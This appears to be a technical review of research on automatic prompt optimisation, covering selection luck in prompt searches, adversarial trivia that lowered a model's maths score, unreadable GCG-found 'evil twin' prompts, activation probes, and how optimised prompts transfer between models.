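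They reached a more favourable verdict by judging each prompt on its average score over both sets of questions and on the gap between the two scores. The average is inflated because it includes the questions that the optimiser used to choose the prompt. The gap is hard to interpret because the sets don't seem equally difficult. On Llama 2 70B, the best "positive thinking" message scored 70% on 100 evaluation questions and 39% on 100 optimisation questions. Picking the best of 60 messages with such similar scores can't explain a 31-point difference.

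A fairer comparison uses only the evaluation questions and compares each optimised prompt with no system message. Across the 12 combinations of model and number of questions, the optimised prompt scored higher in three, the same in three and lower in six. With 100 questions, Mistral scored 39% with the optimised prompt and 35% with no system message. The corresponding scores were 46% and 47% for Llama 2 13B, and 60% and 63% for Llama 2 70B. The 12 comparisons overlap, because each larger set of questions contains the smaller ones, but they show no sign of a general benefit on new questions.

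Mistral's even-or-odd instruction also serves as an accidental changed-meaning test, because it describes the wrong task. The model did no worse with it than with no message, probably because it learned the task from the solved examples, as many of Webson and Pavlick's models did. If the instruction hardly affects performance, a search can return almost any text.

### How chance produces eccentric winners

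Suppose a search tests 50 prompts on 100 questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors above the true value. The winner should therefore score about 71%, which makes it look 11 points better than it is. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points and the winner's false lead is about 3.5 points.

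The expected false lead grows slowly with the number of candidate prompts. On 100 questions, it rises from 11 points with 50 prompts to about 16 with 1,000.

Suppose that five of the 50 equally good prompts are eccentric. An eccentric prompt will then win about one search in ten. People are more likely to write about that search than about the nine that returned something like "Solve the problem carefully", so eccentric winners will seem more common than they are.

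In practice, the errors are not independent, because a search normally tests every prompt on the same questions. Most prompts succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones, so their scores rise and fall together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two prompts' results on the same question, $p$ their true accuracy, $n$ the number of questions, and $c_k$ the expected lead of the best of $k$ prompts in standard errors (2.25 for 50 prompts). The false lead over the average prompt is then about

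$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

For 50 prompts with 60% accuracy, this gives:

| Questions | Independent errors ($\rho = 0$) | Strongly shared errors ($\rho = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |

The "positive thinking" results show how strong this correlation can be. If the 60 messages had been equally good and their errors independent, Llama 2 70B's scores on 100 questions would have had a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. It was actually 1.8, which implies a correlation of at least 0.86. With a standard deviation of 1.8, the best of 60 messages should beat the average by about 4.2 points. The actual winner, which called the model a professor of mathematics and asked it to solve the problem, beat it by 3.8, so its lead needs no special explanation. Some of the spread may still reflect real differences between the messages,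 but we can't tell how much from one score per message.

Testing every prompt on the same 100 questions reduces only the chance differences between their scores. If the questions happen to be easy, every prompt will score too high.

Using more questions reduces the effect of luck, but on varied tasks such as mathematics it can also shrink the real differences between prompts. Gao and colleagues therefore search on only a few problems. They do not establish when a prompt that does well on a small selection will also do well on the rest.

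### What a held-out set can show

On held-out questions, the part of a winning prompt's lead that came from luck disappears, leaving any real advantage. The most sensitive check is to run the winner and a plain prompt on the same new questions and count those the model gets right with only one of the two prompts. Questions with the same result under both prompts don't help determine which is better.

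The Star Trek prompt got 26 of the 50 evaluation questions right, and the empty system message got 30. With these scores, the evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the two disagreed on only four questions and the empty message was right on all four. Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, so even that result could easily be chance. The evaluation therefore gives no reason to think the Star Trek prompt helps, but it doesn't show that the prompt does harm either.

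Detecting small differences takes far more questions. If two prompts produce different results on 12% of questions and the true accuracy of one is 3 points higher, a standard test needs about 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GSM8K's test set has over 1,300, but Battle and Gollapudi stopped at 100 to limit computing time.

### A search for trivia that lowers the score

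The trivia experiment in *GEPA* had a proper held-out test. Agrawal and colleagues reversed their optimiser's goal, so that it searched for additions to a prompt, such as trivia, that would make the model fail. The new prompt could not contradict the task and had to keep all the information needed to solve it.

The search used problems from the 2022 to 2024 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It started from a short prompt that asked the model to answer the question and end with three hash signs followed by its answer, which the prompt represented with the placeholder "<final answer>". The search produced a single prompt to go before every problem. This prompt surrounded the instructions with remarks about honey that never spoils, the length of the Nile, and dolphins that sleep with one eye open.

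Agrawal and colleagues then tested GPT-5 Mini on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with five runs per problem. The original prompt produced correct answers in 76% of the 150 runs, and the new prompt in 10%. They read the outputs and found that most responses to the new prompt ended with the literal placeholder instead of an answer.

They attribute the effect to the extra details interacting with the strict format rule, and argue that the rule alone can't be the cause because the original prompt contained it too.

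### Whether the trivia result shows dependence on surface form

The case for saying that GPT-5 Mini's performance depends on surface form needs four premises:

1. The fall in the score is real.
2. The new prompt asks for the same thing as the original.
3. The model did the task worse.
4. The trivia caused the failure.

The evidence that the fall is real is very strong. The search never used the 2025 problems, so selection can't explain the low score on them. The score fell by 66 points. Five runs of the same problem are not independent, but even if the 150 runs carry no more information than 30 independent ones, the standard error of the difference is at most 13 points.

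It is also plausible that the two prompts set the same task. A person would solve the problem, ignore the honey and write a number in place of the placeholder. In the experiment by Webson and colleagues, people carried on with the task when a template contained an irrelevant sentence. However, one of the added sentences here is an instruction to remember the fact about dolphins "for this task", which wrongly implies that the fact is relevant. The search also reworded the format rule. The original instruction was to give the answer in a certain format, while the new one is to format the answer exactly as shown, so a very literal reader might copy the placeholder. No one gave the two prompts to people, so it remains a reasonable guess that readers would treat them alike.

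If the task includes following instructions, GPT-5 Mini did worse when it printed a placeholder instead of an answer. But the score doesn't show whether it became worse at mathematics, because a response can contain a correct solution and still end with the placeholder. Hua and colleagues' objection that rigid scoring can produce artefacts therefore applies here too.

The weakest premise is that the trivia caused the failure. The search changed two things at once, and the published scores cover only two of the four possible combinations:

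| | No trivia | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Original format rule | 76% | no result |
| Reworded format rule | no result | 10% |

If the reworded rule also produced 10% without the unrelated trivia about honey and dolphins, that trivia would not explain the result. If the score stayed near 76% with either change alone, the best explanation would be the interaction that Agrawal and colleagues propose.

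GPT-5 Mini failed to deliver its answer on most attempts when given an altered prompt that most readers would probably understand in the same way as the original. This counts as sensitivity to surface form whichever change was responsible, since even the reworded format rule seems to keep its meaning. The result isn't good evidence that trivia impair mathematical reasoning.

Testing randomly chosen trivia of the same length would show whether irrelevant facts in general cause the failure or whether the search found an unusual combination. A lenient scorer that accepts the correct answer anywhere in the response would distinguish formatting failures from mathematical errors. It would also help to test the same prompt on other models, including larger and newer ones, because the result comes from one small model and may reflect a quirk in how it handles placeholders.

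It is also easier to lower a score than to raise it. A prompt that disrupts the last line of every answer can bring the score close to zero, but no comparable change to the prompt will make a model solve a hard problem. So even if some irrelevant text lowers scores, there is little reason to expect that other irrelevant text will raise them.

### Which edits go with gains

Researchers can look for patterns across thousands of prompt edits instead of running a controlled experiment on one prompt. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) collected the records of searches with three kinds of optimiser (DSPy, TextGrad and GEPA) on five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, and 11 benchmarks. They compared accuracy before and after each edit. The main analysis covers 2,095 edits from DSPy.

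They described the edits by having GPT-4o rate each prompt from 1 to 10 on features such as clarity and irrelevant content, and by using a program to count words and search the inserted text for stock phrases.

A plain comparison would be misleading, because optimisers make different edits to different prompts. Gong and Wen therefore estimated, from the state of the prompt before the edit, the probability $e$ that the edit would have a given feature. They weighted each edit with the feature in proportion to $1/e$ and each edit without it in proportion to $1/(1-e)$. Suppose an optimiser adds a reminder to 80% of low-scoring prompts and 20% of high-scoring ones. The reminders on low-scoring prompts get a weight of 1.25 and those on high-scoring prompts a weight of 5, so that equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt count equally. Let $A$ be the set of edits with the feature, $B$ the set without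 it, $g_i$ the change in accuracy after edit $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The adjusted difference is the weighted average change in $A$ minus the one in $B$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i\, g_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i} \;-\; \frac{\sum_{j \in B} w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in B} w_j}$$

Four differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons:

| What the edit adds | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain | Where the evidence comes from |
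|---|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant content | Sequential reasoning | −6.0 points | One dataset |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 points | The same single dataset |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points | Two datasets, mostly one of them |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points | Two datasets |

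The finding about irrelevant content bears most directly on eccentric prompts, but it is fragile because it rests on a single task, last letters, and on GPT-4o's judgement of what is irrelevant. Gong and Wen use word count as a rough check on that judgement, but on sequential tasks longer prompts were associated with gains of 9.7 points, the opposite direction. Because length and irrelevance are different things, this result neither refutes nor confirms the finding.

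The mathematics result is also uneven. Before adjustment, reminders were associated with a loss of 27.7 points on one set of arithmetic problems (64 edits) and 1.9 points on GSM8K (14 edits). Models averaged 97% on these tasks before optimisation, so an edit could lower scores much more than it could raise them.

Even a consistent pattern of this kind doesn't show what causes the gains and losses. The weights correct only for differences that the researchers measured, such as prompt length, the model and how far the search had progressed. An optimiser may add "make sure to" after a run of failures, and the phrase would then be associated with poor performance even if it didn't cause it. Gong and Wen raise this possibility and describe their results as associations.

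Luck in selection is another possible confounder. A search keeps a prompt because it scored well, and a high score is partly due to chance, so the next version will tend to score worse regardless of the edit. If optimisers add some kinds of sentence mostly to prompts that have just had a lucky score, those sentences will appear harmful.

The optimiser also inserts several phrases at once in some edits, and no weighting by the earlier prompt can then isolate the effect of any one phrase. Reminders and requests for reasoning, for example, appeared together in 24% of the edits.

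In the same paper's search records, edits that asked for reasoning were associated with a loss of 4.8 points on mathematics, which was not statistically significant. Gong and Wen then ran a small experiment in which they added a structured request for reasoning, with an explicit marker for the answer, to a plain prompt for a small Qwen model. Accuracy on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28% to 60%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the request differed from the optimisers' edits and the marker may have helped the scorer find the answer. But they show that the association alone is not a good reason to delete reasoning instructions.

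### Changing prompts and searches on purpose

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of gains by changing one part of the search at a time and measuring again. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and puzzles about who is lying. Because results varied a lot between runs, in the main experiments they repeated each version of the search 30 times if it accepted every new prompt unchecked, and five times if it first checked new prompts on validation questions.

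In one experiment, researchers gave the optimiser wrong answers to the training questions. This should have ruined the prompts if the search learned from individual questions, but accuracy on the test questions did not fall significantly. The 30-run comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so smaller losses remain possible. The researchers' explanation is that the search mostly finds general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid running out of space, which doesn't depend on the right answer to any one question.

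They also asked a model to rephrase the starting prompt without changing its meaning. The rephrased prompts were not significantly better than the original on any of the three tasks. Asking for an improved prompt, which could include new content, did help on the science questions and the arithmetic. For this model, new instructions seem to have mattered more than new wording.

Trying more candidates can bring real gains as well as lucky scores. On the puzzles, searches that chose among five new prompts at each step did better on the test questions than searches that accepted every new prompt unchecked. Checking a single new prompt at each step brought no significant improvement. The test questions weren't used to choose prompts, so the benefit can't have come from luck in the selection. It probably came from having more chances to find a good prompt.

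One optimised prompt for the puzzles worked because it contained a false statement. Melcer and colleagues tested its eight sections by removing each in turn and by using each alone. The section that stood out stated that the puzzles always have definite answers and instructed the model never to settle for "unknown" too soon. "Unknown" is sometimes correct, but Claude gave that answer far too often and was usually wrong when it did, so a rule against it raised the score.

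The false rule came from a grading mistake during the search. A second model, grading answers without access to the correct ones, wrongly judged that a puzzle had a definite solution, although one character's honesty was impossible to determine. The optimiser turned that feedback into a general rule. Searches that used the correct answers produced more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown", but Claude often gave up early anyway and scored lower.

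Unlike the Star Trek prompt, this one had a real effect on test questions, because the model followed the rule it contained. It looks just as unreliable, since a careful editor would delete its central claim. The benefit depends on how rarely "unknown" is the correct answer, so the rule would probably lower the score on a set of puzzles where that answer is common.

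## Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

Some prompt searches return strings of word fragments and symbols that no reader would recognise as an instruction. This section covers those that have far higher perplexity than readable prompts for the same task but a similar effect, meaning that the model's outputs are similar (a low KL divergence) or its score is at least as good. No fixed perplexity threshold identifies unreadable prompts, since rare names, program code and foreign words are also hard to predict.

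Most of the best-studied examples come from searches that used gradients. They are evidence about how models process strange text, but a gradient-free search wouldn't necessarily find the same strings.

### RLPrompt and the cost of fluency

RLPrompt, which uses no gradients through the target model, often returned gibberish prompts. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues used it to find prompts that make GPT-2 XL rewrite negative reviews as positive ones, or the reverse, while keeping the rest of the content. One was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The five-token prompts had an average perplexity of about 254,000 under GPT-2.

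To test whether readable prompts would work as well, they repeated the search with a fluency constraint that limited each step to the 20 tokens GPT-2 rated most likely to come next. Average perplexity fell to 82, but the content-preservation score also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4, and the overall scores were much lower. One of the fluent prompts was "I love my life (".

The experiment probably exaggerates how much requiring readable prompts hurts performance. Three human-written prompts averaged 64.2 for content, so there were better readable prompts than the ones the constrained search found. That search covered only 20⁵, or 3.2 million, five-token prompts. Each had to begin with a token to which GPT-2 assigns high probability at the start of a text, and such tokens seldom begin an instruction to rewrite a review. The gibberish prompts beat the human-written ones, but nobody had run a search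 to improve the human-written ones.

### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues took a readable prompt and searched for a different string with the same effect, which they call its evil twin. Their search uses GCG, so it needs gradients. It starts with outputs $d_1, \dots, d_n$ that the model produces under the readable prompt $p^*$, and looks for the prompt that makes those outputs most likely:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

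This is a maximum-likelihood problem, which means finding the explanation that makes the observed data most probable. Solving it also minimises the estimated KL divergence between the two prompts, which is the outputs' average log probability under $p^*$ minus their average log probability under $p$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it and use the outputs without knowing $p^*$. If the outputs have an average log probability of −8 under the original prompt, −11 under candidate A and −13 under candidate B, the estimated divergences are 3 for A and 5 for B, so A has both the higher likelihood and the lower divergence.

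The main test used 100 prompts from a set of everyday instructions, with 100 outputs for each from Vicuna 7B, a small chat model from 2023. For comparison, GPT-4 read the same outputs and wrote a prompt that could have produced them. GCG's string was closer to the original than GPT-4's prompt in 54% of cases when GCG started from arbitrary tokens, and in 92% when it started from GPT-4's prompt.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 generated the alternative "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The evil twin, a garbled string ending in "of stars efect", had a divergence of 4.4. A typical output was therefore about 80 times less likely under the twin than under the original, and about 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's question. Over a whole output of 100 tokens, these factors would average about 1.05 and 1.18 per token.

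These twins outperform imperfect reconstructions of the original prompts, which is a weaker result than outperforming readable text in general. For example, GPT-4 reconstructed "Name two ways to aerate soil" as "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which drops the number of ways and adds a garden. The twin kept "aerate soil" and included the Hungarian word for "two" followed by a fragment that begins with "ways", so in this case it preserved more of the request than the fluent question did.

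Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the twins more readable. Penalizing improbable text produced twins with fewer strange tokens, but the twin made without the penalty was closer to the original in 70% of cases. In a separate test, they removed the tokens that don't appear in a body of English text, about 15,000 of the 32,000 in the vocabulary. This made no significant difference to how close the twins were to the originals, so many of the foreign characters were probably unnecessary.

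### Earlier work on machine-made prompts

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared machine-made and human prompts on factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to. It used AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided method, to find five-token prompts for two small models from Meta.

| Model | Prompts | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Human | 29.5% | 600 |
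| OPT-350M | Machine-made | 43.4% | 40,900 |
| OPT-1.3B | Human | 28.8% | 400 |
| OPT-1.3B | Machine-made | 46.1% | 30,300 |

The machine-made prompts had an advantage because AutoPrompt tuned them on up to 1,000 known facts of each kind, while the human prompts had no such tuning. One of AutoPrompt's prompts for the continent task contained the word "Antarctica", which indicates the topic but may also have made the model more likely to give one frequent answer.

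Kervadec and colleagues then measured how much the active units inside the models overlapped between prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and only 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. They also ran AutoPrompt on untrained copies of the larger model, and the resulting prompts scored 0% in nearly all cases, so these strings exploit something the model acquires during training.

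*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) summarises a related 2024 study in which Cherepanova and Zou also used GCG to study gibberish inputs. Small changes to the tokens made the strings less effective, and effective strings were easier to find when the target text was short and came from a familiar kind of source, such as Wikipedia.

### Unnatural languages

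Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether a model can use the information in an unreadable text, as well as reproduce one set of outputs. For a natural text $S$, they look for a string $x$ from which several models can recover $S$:

$$S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here $M$ stands for the models used in the search and $t$ for a reconstruction task, such as translating the string into natural language. The search uses gradients and works as follows:

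1. Shuffle the words of the original text and insert exclamation marks at random.
2. Use each model's gradients to find promising replacement tokens for every position.
3. Create a batch of candidates, each with one token changed.
4. Score every candidate by how likely the models are to recover the original text from it.
5. Keep the best candidate and return to step 2.

The two search models were Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Even on the reconstruction task, the strings produced exact translations for only 56% of the texts in one dataset and 66% in the other.

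Duan and colleagues then left each question in plain English and replaced only the text it was about. Their first test, SynContextQA, has 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so a model can't answer from memory. A program checked the answers for keywords. The second, SimGSM8K, has 100 fairly easy problems from the GSM8K mathematics set, for which finding a keyword isn't enough.

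The control was the shuffled text with exclamation marks from step 1. It contains all the original words, so if the final string scores higher, the search added something useful. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the natural text, the shuffled control and the final string.

| Model | SynContextQA: natural / shuffled / found | SimGSM8K: natural / shuffled / found |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (used in search) | 89 / 55 / 93 | 85 / 20 / 42 |
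| Vicuna 7B (used in search) | 96 / 40 / 86 | 63 / 12 / 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 / 29 / 63 | 58 / 18 / 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 / 35 / 65 | 97 / 21 / 41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 / 73 / 93 | 100 / 38 / 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 / 73 / 93 | 91 / 32 / 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 / 61 / 88 | 95 / 25 / 53 |

Every model did better with the found string than with the shuffled text on both tests. On the mathematics problems, every model did worse with the found string than with the natural text, usually by a wide margin. The margin for Llama 3 8B depended on the format. It scored 50% with the found string and 58% with the natural text in one format, but 40% and 77% when the text came in an earlier message than the question.

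The strings have more in common with the original prompts than they appear to. One problem begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its unnatural version mixes code fragments and unrelated words with the original ones, but it keeps all three numbers and the words "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar" and "arms". Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their method inevitably keeps some of the original tokens. When they excluded those tokens, performance was significantly worse.

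A second comparison is less convincing than the shuffled control. The researchers kept only the most influential 70% of the original tokens. Llama 3 70B scored 24% with these shortened texts and 75% with the unnatural ones. But the shortened text about Carly omits the number 14, so no reader could solve the problem from it. The gap may be due more to missing facts than to any special quality of the unnatural texts.

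Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on 1,000 instructions in unnatural form, each paired with its normal answer. In head-to-head comparisons with models trained on the readable instructions, these models won 47% to 52% of the time, where 50% is a tie. Models trained with random or empty instructions did much worse. This is further evidence that the strings hold usable information about the original instructions, though it comes from fine-tuning rather than prompt search.

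### Detecting optimised prompts from activations

If a readable prompt and its evil twin lead to similar outputs, the model might also process them similarly. Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They used GCG to make twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They ranked the individual activations by how much their average differed between natural and optimised prompts, then trained a probe on only the top few.

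The probes distinguished optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. In two controls, which compared natural prompts with other natural prompts and with random ones, accuracy was close to chance. The second result is puzzling, because random tokens should look at least as unusual as optimised ones. If it holds, the probes detect something specific to optimised prompts rather than gibberish in general.

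The activations that identify a twin don't seem to be what makes it work. In most layers, setting them to zero did about as much damage to natural prompts as to optimised ones. In the instruction-tuned models, a prompt and its twin had similar representations in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few.

A company could use such a probe to flag suspicious inputs to its own model, but the probe requires the model's activations, which someone with black-box access doesn't have.

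### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, unreadable prompts show that models respond to patterns without meaning. A string works because its tokens happen to push the model's calculations in the right direction. On the other reading, the strings carry meaning in a form that people cannot read. The two make different predictions:

| Test | Patterns without meaning | Meaning in an unreadable form |
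|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens | The effect disappears, because the pattern is gone | The harm is no greater than for readable text |
| Delete or replace a token | The damage has little to do with what the token means | Relevant words matter most, and replacing one changes the output to match |
| Use the string for a new task | The effect disappears | The model can still use the content |

In the evil twins study, Melamed and colleagues measured how far shuffling each prompt moved its output distribution, and the results depended on the model. In the Pythia models, readable prompts were more sensitive to order than their unreadable twins in nearly every pair. In Mistral 7B this was true of only 25% of pairs, and in Vicuna there was no significant difference.

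Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They used a variant of GCG to find ten-token strings that made a model produce exactly the same continuation as a natural text. They then shuffled both and measured how much of the continuation remained, on a scale where 1 means identical. With Pythia 6.9B, the average was 0.03 for the machine-made strings and 0.02 for the natural text. Order mattered for both, so the result doesn't support one reading over the other. The test may also be too strict, since a shuffled prompt can lead to a sensible continuation in different words.

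Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73% of the machine-made strings by deleting tokens without changing the continuation. They then tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common ones. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these were often related in meaning to the original, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes. The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation.

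Some replacements changed the output in a way that made sense. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest in Canada. But this wasn't consistent: among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

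The natural prompts behaved much like the machine-made ones. On average, 61% of their tokens could be removed without changing the continuation, and they too had keywords, fillers and a crucial last token. The fact that part of a gibberish string doesn't affect the continuation is therefore no sign that the model processes the string in a special way.

By contrast, the evil twins study found that replacing a token with the marker for an unknown word generally did more damage to the twins than to readable prompts, even though many of the twins' tokens looked irrelevant. But this test used only one, unusual substitute, which may disrupt the model. Rakotonirina and colleagues found a harmless substitute for 76% of tokens when they had 10,000 to choose from.

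The best evidence that the strings carry meaning is that models used them to answer questions that had played no part in the search. Duan and colleagues optimised their strings for translation back into English, yet GPT-4o solved 53% of the mathematics problems from them, compared with 25% from the shuffled words. A meaningless string that triggered one output would be unlikely to help with another.

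The second reading is therefore more accurate for the strings of Duan and colleagues, but "a form people cannot read" overstates the difference. Much of the meaning is in ordinary words that a patient reader can pick out. Rakotonirina and colleagues marked the tokens that seemed important in their own strings while they could see the continuation. Those tokens had a median of two harmless substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. A fairer test would be to give people the unnatural mathematics problems and count how many they could solve.

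The case that unreadable prompts carry meaning is much weaker for prompts like RLPrompt's, which are only a few tokens long and were found by a search that did not start from the words of a readable instruction. "Compare" may hint at rewriting a review, but nobody has tested whether such a prompt also helps on a second task that depends on the same instruction. The two readings may therefore apply to different kinds of string. Most of the results also come from small models, and the strongest model Duan and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

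### Why an optimiser model rarely finds such strings

A search run by an optimiser model rarely includes gibberish candidates, because the model writes ordinary prose. GCG replaces tokens without regard for grammar, so a readable starting prompt can become fragments. In the evil twins study, GCG usually turned GPT-4's fluent prompt into an unintelligible one that matched the target more closely. GCG could therefore reach better-scoring strings by starting from GPT-4's suggestions, although GPT-4 had not searched for such strings.

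RLPrompt also uses a language model to write prompts, but its prompts are unreadable because it trains a layer of that model on the reward. This training changes the probability of each token until strings that the original model would almost never write become likely. Methods such as OPRO and GEPA give the optimiser model scores or comments as text without changing its weights, so it continues to write ordinary prose.

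## How far optimised prompts carry over to other models

Companies often replace their models, so a team may soon want to use a prompt optimised for one model on another. It is hard to predict how well this will work. In one 2026 benchmark, one optimised prompt helped all seven of the other models it was tried on, while another hurt five of seven.

### Retained gain

A transferred prompt can raise a model's score and still do worse than a prompt optimised on that model. Retained gain measures how much of the possible improvement survives the move. Let $S_r(p)$ be the receiving model's score with prompt $p$. Let $p_0$ be the starting prompt, $p_s$ the prompt optimised on the source model, and $p_r$ the prompt optimised on the receiving model itself. Then

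$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{S_r(p_s) - S_r(p_0)}{S_r(p_r) - S_r(p_0)}$$

The ratio is the transferred gain divided by the native gain. If the native gain is positive, 100% means the transferred prompt works as well as the native one, 0% means it works only as well as the starting prompt, and a negative value means it works worse than the starting prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B and used the resulting prompts unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised the average score on six benchmarks by 9.00 points, while prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 12.19. The retained gain is 9.00/12.19, or about 74%, but it varies widely between benchmarks:

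| Benchmark | Native gain | Transferred gain | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.00 | 27.67 | 89% |
| IFBench | 4.93 | 2.04 | 41% |
| HoVer | 5.34 | 8.34 | 156% |
| PUPA | 15.90 | 11.48 | 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 3.34 | 33% |
| LiveBench-Math | 5.93 | 1.11 | 19% |
| Average | 12.19 | 9.00 | 74% |

HotpotQA accounts for about half of the total transferred gain. Without it, the retained gain is about 62%. The two mathematics benchmarks retained the smallest share of their gains, and the 3.34 points on AIME amount to one more problem out of 30. On HoVer the retained gain was 156%, so a transferred prompt can beat a native one, but the ratio is unreliable when the native gain is small. For example, a native gain of 0.2 points and a transferred gain of 0.4 would give a retained gain of 200%, even though both gains could be noise.

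The prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B helped GPT-4.1 Mini almost as much as they had helped Qwen3 8B, whose average rose by 9.62 points. They also beat the prompts that three other optimisers (MIPROv2, TextGrad and Trace) found by searching on GPT-4.1 Mini directly, which gained between 3.27 and 6.11 points. On these tasks, the choice of optimiser mattered more than which model was used for the search.

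The loss of 26% has at least two possible causes, because each model was both the target and the optimiser model in its own search. The prompts from Qwen3 8B may have been fitted to that model's particular weaknesses, or Qwen3 8B, as the weaker model, may have been worse at diagnosing errors and writing instructions. Using the same optimiser model in both searches would separate these causes.

### The chess benchmark

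Lesort and colleagues, whose study dates from October 2026, used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimiser model throughout and tested many more pairs of models. They ran six optimisers on eight target models, three times each. Every search started from a one-sentence instruction to find the single best move. Besides GEPA and MIPROv2, they tested:

- BootstrapFewShot adds examples, which are puzzles that the target model has already solved.
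- BootstrapRandomSearch tries many sets of such examples and keeps the best.
- COPRO rewrites the instruction, guided only by scores.
- SIMBA, like MIPROv2, changes both the instruction and the examples.

The table shows the percentage of the 559 test puzzles that each model solved with the starting prompt and with its best optimiser, averaged over three runs.

| Target model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Optimised | Native gain |
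|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | SIMBA | 5.90 | +0.06 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | GEPA | 9.30 | +2.03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | GEPA | 10.44 | +1.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | GEPA | 12.28 | +0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | GEPA | 16.28 | +1.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | SIMBA | 33.87 | +7.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | none | – | none |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.90 | SIMBA | 32.74 | +0.84 |

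The gains for Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini were statistically significant, although Lesort and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. The optimised Gemini model overtook Luna and Muse Spark, which had both started above it.

The transfer test used one prompt from each model except Luna, whose best prompt was the original. It applied each of these seven prompts to the seven other models, giving 49 pairs. The average score rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

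Gemini's prompt had the largest native gain, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Jev's prompt raised all seven, by between 0.18 points (a single puzzle) and 3.10 points. The largest gain was on DeepSeek, which rose from 14.49% to 17.59%. This was more than any optimiser had achieved on DeepSeek itself, so the retained gain was about 173%. With the starting prompt, Jev solved only half as many puzzles as DeepSeek, so a weak source model can produce a useful prompt for a stronger one.

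The overall count is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. If rises and falls were equally likely and the pairs were independent, at least 31 rises among 47 changes would happen about one time in 50. But the pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in seven of them. Without Jev's prompt, the scores rose in 24 pairs and fell in 16, which could easily happen by chance.

In the significance tests for single pairs, four models improved significantly with prompts from other models, but two or three of the 49 tests would reach the 5% level by chance even if no prompt had any effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical outputs on every run, so Lesort and colleagues marked any change in its score as significant. Such a change is real for these 559 puzzles but may not appear on others.

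They also chose which prompts to transfer by their scores on the test puzzles, taking the best single run from up to 18 per model. This inflates the native gains, because the winning prompt may happen to suit those puzzles. Running the chosen prompts three times averages out random variation in the answers but doesn't remove this advantage. Some of the advantage could carry over to other models, because the same prompt may suit those puzzles for more than one model. Repeating the transfer test on new puzzles would solve the problem, and the benchmark includes scripts for generating them.

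The native results may explain why Gemini's prompt failed. The four optimisers that add solved puzzles as examples each raised Gemini's score by at least 6 points, while COPRO and GEPA raised it by 2.8 and 0.7, so its best prompt almost certainly contains examples. But BootstrapFewShot, which only adds examples, lowered Luna's score by 8.5 points and Muse Spark's by 3.0, even though each model's examples came from its own correct answers.

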